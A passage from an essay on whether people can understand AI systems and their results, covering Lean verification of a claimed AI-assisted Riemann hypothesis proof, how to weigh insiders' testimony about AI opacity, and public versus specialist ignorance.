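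Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the AlphaZero study, is cautious about extending its results to science. In 2018 she showed that popular methods for interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks worked. She later decided to try to pass on part of a network's knowledge instead of describing the whole network. According to 72news.ru, she accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in research, and she doubts that scientists would be satisfied with solving problems if they couldn't explain the method to colleagues. She sees no guarantee that researchers will learn much from complex scientific networks, but considers the work urgent.

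Chess has advantages for teaching that most sciences lack. AlphaZero can supply as many example positions as a student needs, each with a move that is probably better than the student's, and can check a new answer in seconds. A network that predicts the properties of new materials may have no comparable examples to offer, and checking one of its predictions could take months in a laboratory. A grandmaster can also win with an idea she can't explain, whereas a chemist has to tell other people how to repeat her result.

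In an Asimov Press essay, the "legibility problem" is the risk that people will be unable to understand the science AI systems produce, even if they can see inside the systems. The essay warns that discoveries could be "effectively stranded" in more machine output than any human institution can sort through or use. Regulators already approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, so people might use some of these discoveries without understanding them. But someone would first have to notice that a discovery was worth testing.

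## Mathematical proofs that can be checked but not yet understood

Testing an AI system's prediction about a new material can take months in a laboratory, but a computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes if someone has written it in a language the computer can verify. People can therefore be sure that a theorem is true without understanding any of the ideas in its proof. In November 2026, computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody fully understood the proof, including the mathematician who released it.

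### How Lean checks a proof

About a century ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, as Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recounts. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones by a simple rule, which says that if *A* and "*A* implies *B*" are both on the list, *B* may be added. For example:

1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
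3. Therefore 12 is even.

Someone checking the third line only has to see that the "if" part of line 2 matches line 1 and the "then" part matches line 3. She doesn't need to know what "even" means. (In a complete proof, the first two lines would need proofs of their own.)

The programming language Lean uses a related idea. Every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof that *A* implies *B* is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. A small program called the *kernel* works out the type of the whole expression and compares it with the theorem. To confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, it can apply the definition of addition until the two sides match:

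2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = next(3) = 4

Mathematicians rarely write such steps themselves. Instead, they use commands called tactics to search for them. The kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. The kernel itself could contain a mistake, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

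If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three problems this does not rule out. The author may have added an axiom that assumes what she was supposed to prove, or used a shortcut, such as the placeholder "sorry", that lets an unproved step through. Software can find both. The third problem is that the formal statement may not mean what its title says, and people have to judge that.

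Suppose a programmer wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but her definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Then any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1), and both parts count as "prime". The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

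Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to rule out each one.

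The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could *survey* this proof, meaning go through it and see that it was right. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on a computer experiment, so mathematical knowledge had become partly empirical. In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston interpreted the controversy differently. He thought few people seriously doubted the theorem, and that people were unhappy because the computation had not helped them understand why it was true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes his view that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

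Better checking addresses much of Tymoczko's objection. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal version of the four-colour proof, so people no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs. But the formal version explains no more than the original did, so it doesn't address Thurston's concern.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For complex numbers *s* with real part above 1, the function is

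ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database lists more than 103 billion of these, and all have real part 1/2, but no number of examples can prove that there are no exceptions.

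The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to *x* is at most (√*x* ln *x*)/(8π) when *x* is above about 2,700. For a million, this limit is about 550.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper explaining the argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The archive also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far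 outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

A person reading one line every ten seconds, without sleep, would take about five and a half years to read the code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to accept the proof and another took about 28 minutes. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

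People also had good reason to trust the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a version for Mathlib over a year earlier, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Volunteers read the definitions and confirmed that his theorem used them unchanged. They also combined his proof with existing work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers already known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal statement had been wrong, this derivation would probably have failed. Maier reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, said the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

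### The joke and the shorter versions

Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to publish. The number appeared in news stories around the world. Three days later he explained that it was a joke, and that he had tried to signal this by making the opening theorem absurdly pedantic. In his apology, quoted by Business Standard, he also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The code did exist, though, and had passed its checks. Some journalists missed the correction, and in December MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still described the 250,000 pages as a real attempt to write out the proof.

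On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two much shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the shorter one and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves exactly the same five theorems and that all six kernels he used accepted it. Because the theorems no longer depend on the original, a mistake in checking the original would matter less.

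### How much mathematicians now understand

By early December mathematicians could explain the main strategy fairly well. It builds on a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, counting the solutions of an equation. The method uses the rule that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, counting repeated roots separately. For example, (*x* − 1)³ has degree 3 and the root 1 three times. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated root at every solution. If its degree is 1,000 and every solution is a root at least 20 times, there are at most 1,000 / 20 = 50 solutions.

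Whole numbers have no repeated roots, but they can be divisible by a prime many times. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576 in size, so showing that it is also smaller than this gives a contradiction. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the new proof as a similar conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. To get enough divisibility, the proof uses a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of primes, so a range of a million would need roughly a thousand lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with this idea.

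The chain gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. The rest of the proof, as *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, lays it out, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the zeta function has a zero with real part *β* greater than 1/2.
2. Then the weighted sum for primes up to *x* would sometimes rise to about *x*^*β*.
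3. But the chain of theta lifts keeps it below about *x*^(1/2 + *ε*), where *ε* can be as small as one likes, over long stretches of arbitrarily large numbers.
4. These contradict each other if *x* is large enough. For *β* = 0.6 and *x* = 10^20, the sum would have to reach about 10^12 while staying close to 10^10.
5. So there are no such zeros. Because the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, there are none on the other side either.

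People now understand the second half of the argument, which derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, much better than the first. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that needs the limit only on average, and only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. But Holtz says that the note does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, whose second version dates from 22 November, has the same gap, because it reduces the limit to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms and proves none of them outright.

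Others have tried to write out the whole proof. Root.cz mentions versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, prepared largely by AI, which no independent person had fully reviewed by the start of December. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that Siniša Slijepčević and colleagues in Zagreb used their own AI platform to turn the entire proof into a readable article within days. If these versions are accurate, specialists can study them, but few people, if any, yet seem able to explain from start to finish why the upper limit holds.

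The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal published a full account in January 2027, Alpöge could not receive the money before 2029. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

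### Results with less checking behind them

Other AI results from 2026 have had weaker checks, so they don't all warrant the same confidence. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. A Navier–Stokes proof exists in Lean, but that is weaker evidence than the repeated independent checks of the Riemann proof.

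In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706, while The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. One of the best known, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unverified when the Financial Times interviewed the number theorist Dongryul Kim. According to a summary by mosregtoday.ru, Kim says the proof helped him simplify his own work, but he does not know whether anyone understands it. A proof can evidently be useful before anyone has checked or understood it, although work that depends on it is no more secure than the proof.

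Some results have been only partly checked. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. The Lean code compiles, but it assumes three theorems from the literature as axioms. Until people have confirmed that these axioms match the published theorems, the check shows only that the extension is true if the axioms are true.

### What a proof is for

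The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think a formal check leaves out what matters most. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp, share and learn from. They also value proof because it frees people from relying on testimony. Anyone who doubts a theorem can, in principle, go through its proof herself, but someone who accepts an unreadable proof has to trust a machine.

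The argument about testimony seems to be the weaker of the two. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often trust results from fields they don't know, and that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. A sceptic can also write her own kernel, understand every line of it and run it on Alpöge's files. She would still rely on her computer, but this is more like using a calculator than believing a colleague. The Riemann hypothesis also has a rival proof, which people can read but no computer has verified. Alessandro Masullo worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and his 900-page draft became public hours after Alpöge's announcement. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, found it credible and without major gaps, but it is unfinished. Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true should put more trust in the proof Alpöge announced, even though nobody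 can read it.

Their argument about insight is much stronger, and many mathematicians share it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London points out that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding it might lead to new conjectures or whole new fields (HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*). There is some evidence for this from an earlier result. In August 2026 Anthropic released an ordinary paper, with Claude as its author, on how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, the line with real part 1/2. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include a new proof of that result from September and an improvement from October. People could build on the paper quickly because they could read it. (Axiom Math's extension suggests that AI systems may be able to build on an unreadable proof as well,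 in which case people could fall further behind.)

Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that mathematicians aim to understand *why* a result is true, much as the physicist Mario Krenn says of his own field. But she calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people built, which is a good reason to expect that people can eventually learn it. A proof made from familiar concepts may be very hard to follow, but its concepts are not cognitively closed to us.

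The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October he still thought the hypothesis was beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The neuroscientist Tony Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. Tao was wrong about the date. He may have been right about the new connection, since the proof links the primes to theta lifts in a way that surprised specialists, but mathematicians won't get the benefit he described until they understand that link.

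For some purposes verification is enough. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician who uses one of them needs to know only that the assumption is true. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, goes further and sees complaints about insight as familiar goalpost-moving, in which people decide that a task does not show real intelligence as soon as a program can do it. This may be true of people judging how intelligent AI is, but it is a poor reply to Thurston, who asked for more than theorems decades before language models existed. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

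The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had set out a sensible compromise in June. It says that proofs should provide both certainty and understanding, and suggests that professional bodies could require a description of an AI proof's central arguments, as well as formal verification where appropriate. If mathematicians follow it, their standards will not have changed in Kuhn's sense. They accepted the Riemann hypothesis within days on the basis of a check alone, which is new for a problem of this importance. But many then treated the missing explanation as a problem to solve, and several groups started on it immediately.

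### Whether the length measured depth

Most of the length of the 17-million-line proof had nothing to do with the depth of its ideas, so its length is weak evidence of a mind far beyond ours. Five days after its release, Sernau and his colleagues released a compact version that proves the same theorems in less than 0.5% as many lines. Techno-Science (2026) suggests that an AI system may first find a proof without trying to keep it short, and simplify it later. Simplifying it is fairly safe because Lean can check after every change that the proof still works.

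Letovsky explains how such bloat can arise. A proof becomes shorter when its author names a repeated argument and then cites it by name. If a 500-line argument occurs 2,000 times, writing it out every time takes a million lines, while stating it once and citing it in two lines each time takes 4,500. Bessis, a former research mathematician, describes a theorem from his own work that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, but finding the concepts was hard. An AI system that produces a correct proof without good definitions has not done some of the most valuable work.

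Length is also a poor measure of how hard a proof is to understand. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. Formal proofs spell out steps that a specialist would skip, so they are usually much longer than ordinary ones. Saha expects mathematicians to be able to write this proof in fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000. About a hundred mathematicians have already produced a proof of roughly 10,000 pages, for the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of the twentieth century.

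However, better exposition won't remove all the difficulty. The proof draws on so many areas of number theory that few people are experts in all of them, and Alpöge had little mastery of some. A team of specialists could divide it up, but someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together.

There is a more general reason to think that some theorems will always be beyond us. If a rule could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so no such rule exists, and some short theorems must have only enormously long proofs. A machine might one day find and check a proof of one of these theorems that no person could finish reading. The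 Riemann hypothesis is not such a theorem. At a minute a line, a person could read the compact edition in about 1,270 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work, though she would probably need years of study first to understand it.

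## How much weight insiders' uncertainty deserves

Most people cannot record a network's activations or search the transcripts of 1,200 agents, so they have to decide how far to believe the people who can. Some of those people say they do not understand what they have built. This is odd expert testimony, since experts usually testify to what they know. How much it should persuade an outsider depends mostly on whether the expert would have said the same thing about a system she fully understood.

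### Goldman's tests for trusting an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other when she cannot judge the subject herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
2. whether other experts agree
3. what people qualified to judge the experts think of them, including any formal credentials
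4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these tests, but he admitted that a layperson can rarely find out what an expert's record is. Some later philosophers doubt that she can apply the tests reliably without being an expert herself. The tests still help to separate the claims an outsider can check from those she has to take on trust.

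Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a layperson cannot assess whether it is true and *exoteric* if she can. "This feature stands for Texas" is esoteric. But much of the argument for opacity is exoteric, including the point that knowing the training rule is different from knowing what the trained network does. A layperson can also watch how people handle objections. When an interviewer suggested to Hinton that designers must know how their systems work, he answered directly. The claim that such ignorance is unprecedented is harder to defend, because doctors have long used anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. Goldman treats handling objections well as a sign of expertise, but an inconclusive one, since a skilled debater can seem better informed than she is.

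Insiders' views deserve extra weight only on questions within their expertise. Hinton's research on neural networks and Olah's years of studying their internals make both men good judges of whether anyone can understand how one works. Clark works on policy, so when he says that people cannot fully explain a model, he is probably relying partly on what colleagues have told him. Expertise in computer science doesn't qualify anyone to say that humans could *never* understand such a system, because that claim is about the limits of human minds.

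The agreement extends well beyond the companies. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written by experts led by the academic computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that researchers "currently cannot generate human-understandable accounts" of how general-purpose models reach their outputs. The experts disagreed about several other matters, including what the models could do and how risky they were, so they did not simply share one outlook.

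Claims that a system *is* explainable deserve the same scrutiny. According to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, had tested on people whether the explanations were understandable. The researchers had expected 30–40%. A researcher who claims to have explained a system therefore does not necessarily have better evidence than one who admits that she has not.

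### Reports about one's own work and forecasts

When a researcher says that her team spent a week on part of a network and could not work out what it did, she is describing something she witnessed. She is unlikely to be wrong that the team failed, though she may be wrong about why. Cammarata, for example, thinks that experts, including his younger self, mistook orderly neurons for disordered ones. An executive who says that AI will outperform Nobel laureates within two years is making a forecast, and running a company gives him only a limited advantage in predicting the future.

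Many statements fall between these two. "Nobody understands these systems" is a generalization from one team's failure to understand them, and an executive who says it is often repeating what his researchers have told him.

Outsiders can test forecasts more easily, because a claim that only experts can assess when it is made may later become one that anyone can check. Goldman's example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there will be able to confirm by looking up. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five well-known predictions about AI by September 2026 and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four incorrect predictions were Hinton's that AI would replace radiologists, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be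 smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often insiders are right.

Experts can also expect too little of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, it favours the first group by a factor of 81/30 = 2.7, which is modest evidence because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

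Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to be careful with his other forecasts. It is a much weaker reason to doubt him when he says that nobody can fully explain a large network, because judging what researchers can do today is different from predicting what hospitals will do in several years. But insiders have also been wrong about what is mysterious, and one of their best-known claims of this kind held up poorly.

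### The model that was said to have taught itself Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report from Google. The presenter, Scott Pelley, said that one of the company's AI programs had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said that with very little prompting the program could now translate all of Bengali.

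Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, soon pointed out that Google's paper on the model, PaLM, listed Bengali among the languages in its training data. Bengali made up a tiny share of the text, but PaLM had trained on 780 billion word fragments, and even 0.01% of that would be 78 million. Google replied that it had never said Bengali was missing from the data, and that nobody had trained the model specifically to translate.

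This reply has some merit, since a model that learns to translate without being explicitly taught to is still interesting. But even that ability had a fairly ordinary source. Later in 2023, Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues at Google found that PaLM's training data unintentionally included more than 30 million pairs of translated passages, covering at least 44 languages.

The claim went wrong as second-hand testimony often does. An executive described other people's work, a presenter made it sound stranger, and viewers came away thinking a machine had learned a language without being trained on it. An insider's surprise is weak evidence of a mystery until someone has looked for an ordinary explanation, starting with the training data. Mitchell could correct this mistake because Google had published a list of the languages in that data. Many companies now reveal much less about what they train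 on, so outsiders may not be able to correct similar mistakes.

### What insiders gain and lose by admitting ignorance

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that shows how much interests can matter. Among studies paid for by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because companies may choose to fund the studies most likely to go well, and researchers may interpret unclear results hopefully.

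In October 2025, after Clark published his speech about a "mysterious creature", David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules to one's own advantage. Frightening talk could help a large company do this because it can afford rules that would ruin a small one. Suppose a safety law cost every developer $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would lose 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would lose 40%.

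Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law, SB 53, that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the charge that the company wanted to crush start-ups, but Anthropic may still gain from talk of mystery. Such talk attracts journalists, and it may persuade investors that a company is close to something extraordinary. The critics of "enchanted determinism" object partly to this. Researchers who study the insides of networks also have a reason to emphasise how little anyone knows, because they need funding to find out more.

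Admitting ignorance can also hurt a company. Legislators have a reason to restrict a product that its maker cannot explain, and lawyers for people the product has harmed can quote the admission in court. Customers may hesitate too. Amodei wrote in a 2025 essay that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work. Other companies benefit when people believe that networks are readable. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, sells tools for interpreting them.

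Insiders occasionally give something up to speak out. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that an Anthropic researcher quit with a warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. A wish to promote Anthropic is an unlikely motive for quitting this way. The resignation is evidence that the researcher was sincere, but not that the warning was right, and the warning was more about danger than about whether anyone can explain a model.

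Interests can influence what people try to find out as well as what they say. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could use an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The participants were users, not developers, but a company in a hurry to release a model might also prefer not to examine it closely. Its staff could then truthfully say that they didn't understand the model, partly because the company hadn't given them time to study it.

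### What surveys of researchers show

The people who speak at conferences and on television may not be typical of AI researchers. A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found a wide range of views. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a description of these views as "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results. Of those researchers, 912 answered a question about whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans could understand. The median answer was "unlikely", which stood for a probability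 of 10–40%, and only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not.

This does not mean that four-fifths of researchers think AI is incomprehensible. The question was about users and a system's explanations of itself. Someone could answer "unlikely" because she expected the stated reasons to differ from the true ones, and still believe that specialists with good tools could discover the true ones. The question also asked for a forecast about 2028 rather than a judgment of the systems that existed in 2023. Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. Their median estimate was about an even chance that at least some leading systems could then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. This suggests that many of them expected understanding to come eventually, but later than 2028, although part of the difference may come from the wording, since "at least some" systems is an easier standard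 to meet than "typical" ones.

The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 19,874 invitations brought in 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 were from people the survey was meant to reach. In the most quoted result, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. That figure is poor evidence about opacity, because a researcher might fear a system she fully understood if she thought the wrong people would control it.

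The survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, the insiders who make headlines, because those companies have been publishing less in the venues used to find respondents. The answers also predate Anthropic's work on circuits and everything that happened in 2026, so they cannot show whether any of it changed researchers' minds.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In the latest round, respondents saw a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of every *occupation* being automated only by 2098. Other answers are more stable. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of the question about extinction produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%. The organisers wrote that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", as quoted in Gizmodo's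 *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen results that the academics had not, or people who already expected explosive growth may have been more likely to join the companies.

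Insiders disagree more about how well people will eventually understand AI models than about how well they do now. Amodei expects reliable diagnosis of models within a decade, Olah worries that much of a network may remain hidden, and Cammarata and Nanda dispute how many neurons people can already interpret. None of the four claims he can explain everything a frontier model does. A layperson can reasonably accept that limit and leave the disputed questions open.

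### How far one statement should move an outsider

An insider's admission that specialists do not understand a system is evidence that they understand it poorly, but not proof. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts with even odds on whether specialists understand a system well or poorly. She thinks an insider would say "We do not understand it" with probability 60% if specialists understood it poorly and 20% if they understood it well. The statement is three times as likely if they understand it poorly, so hearing it moves her odds from 1:1 to 3:1 and raises the probability of poor understanding from 50% to 75%.

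Now suppose she divides poor understanding into two possibilities, one in which people will eventually understand the system and one in which they never could. She initially thinks the first is four times as likely, and an insider would be equally likely to make the statement in either case.

| | Probability before | Chance of the statement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists understand it well | 50% | 20% | 25% |
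| They do not understand it yet | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| They never could | 10% | 60% | 15% |

The last possibility has become more likely, but only because the first has become less likely. "Not yet" is still four times as likely as "never", so she can't use the statement to tell which kind of ignorance this is, however honest and well qualified the insider may be. For that, she needs evidence that would look different in the two cases, such as whether new tools keep letting researchers explain things they couldn't explain with older ones.

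The same method can account for incentives. If talk of mystery is good for business, an insider might make the statement even about a system that specialists understood well. Raising the chance of this from 20% to 50% reduces the ratio from 3 to 1.2, and the statement then raises the probability of poor understanding only from 50% to about 55%. If the admission would hurt the insider, the chance is lower. At 5%, the ratio would be 12 and the probability about 92%. Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly about which of these numbers is closer to the truth.

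### Why ten colleagues are not ten witnesses

If ten insiders independently reached and stated the same conclusion, the outsider could multiply the odds by three ten times. The odds would be 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, and she could be practically certain that specialists understood the system poorly. But colleagues at one company study the same models with the same tools and read the same internal reports. If nine of them are only repeating what the tenth found, the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

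Goldman proves that if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no support once a layperson has taken his opinion into account, even though each follower is just as reliable as he is. A second witness adds support only if, given what the first has said, she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, she might have run her own experiment, or looked for mistakes in the first witness's reasoning and found none.

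Colleagues may also think alike because of who joins a company and what they hear there. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know far more about AI than the public does, so they may well be right. But people with high expectations of AI are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, which would also produce this sort of agreement.

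Most colleagues form their views partly independently. Suppose we start at even odds, the first colleague's statement multiplies them by 3, and each of the other nine, having checked a little of the work, multiplies them by 1.1. Together the ten bring the odds to 3 × 1.1^9, or about 7 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Two people who had investigated separately, say one at the company and one at a university with her own tools and access to the same model, would each multiply the odds by 3, bringing them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

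## Why AI looks opaque to the public

A researcher who has spent years trying to explain a neural network and a person who has never thought about one can both truthfully say "I don't know how it works". People who talk about AI's mystery often treat these statements as equivalent, though the researcher's is evidence about the network and the other person's mostly reflects what she has had reason to learn.

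### Two kinds of ignorance

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to summarise his lease, and the summary leaves out the clause that forbids pets. He doesn't know how a chatbot produces text or why this one left out that clause. A developer could explain in ten minutes how it produces text, by describing weights, training and next-word prediction, but perhaps nobody could explain why it left out the clause. Because the man knows neither answer, he can't tell which of his questions experts can answer.

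Not knowing what experts know is normal and mostly harmless. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), the psychologist Frank Keil argues that laypeople's understanding of how things work is "remarkably coarse" and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. Science succeeds anyway, partly because scientists learn to rely on what other people understand. A woman with a broken boiler doesn't need to understand it if she can call an engineer who does, but relying on experts doesn't help when no expert knows the answer.

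A layperson's bafflement is therefore almost no evidence about how well specialists understand AI. Suppose 90% of people would find AI baffling if specialists understood it well, and 92% would if specialists understood it poorly. Someone who considers both cases equally likely and then meets a baffled layperson should raise the probability that specialists understand AI poorly from 50% to about 50.5%.

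### What people think a chatbot does

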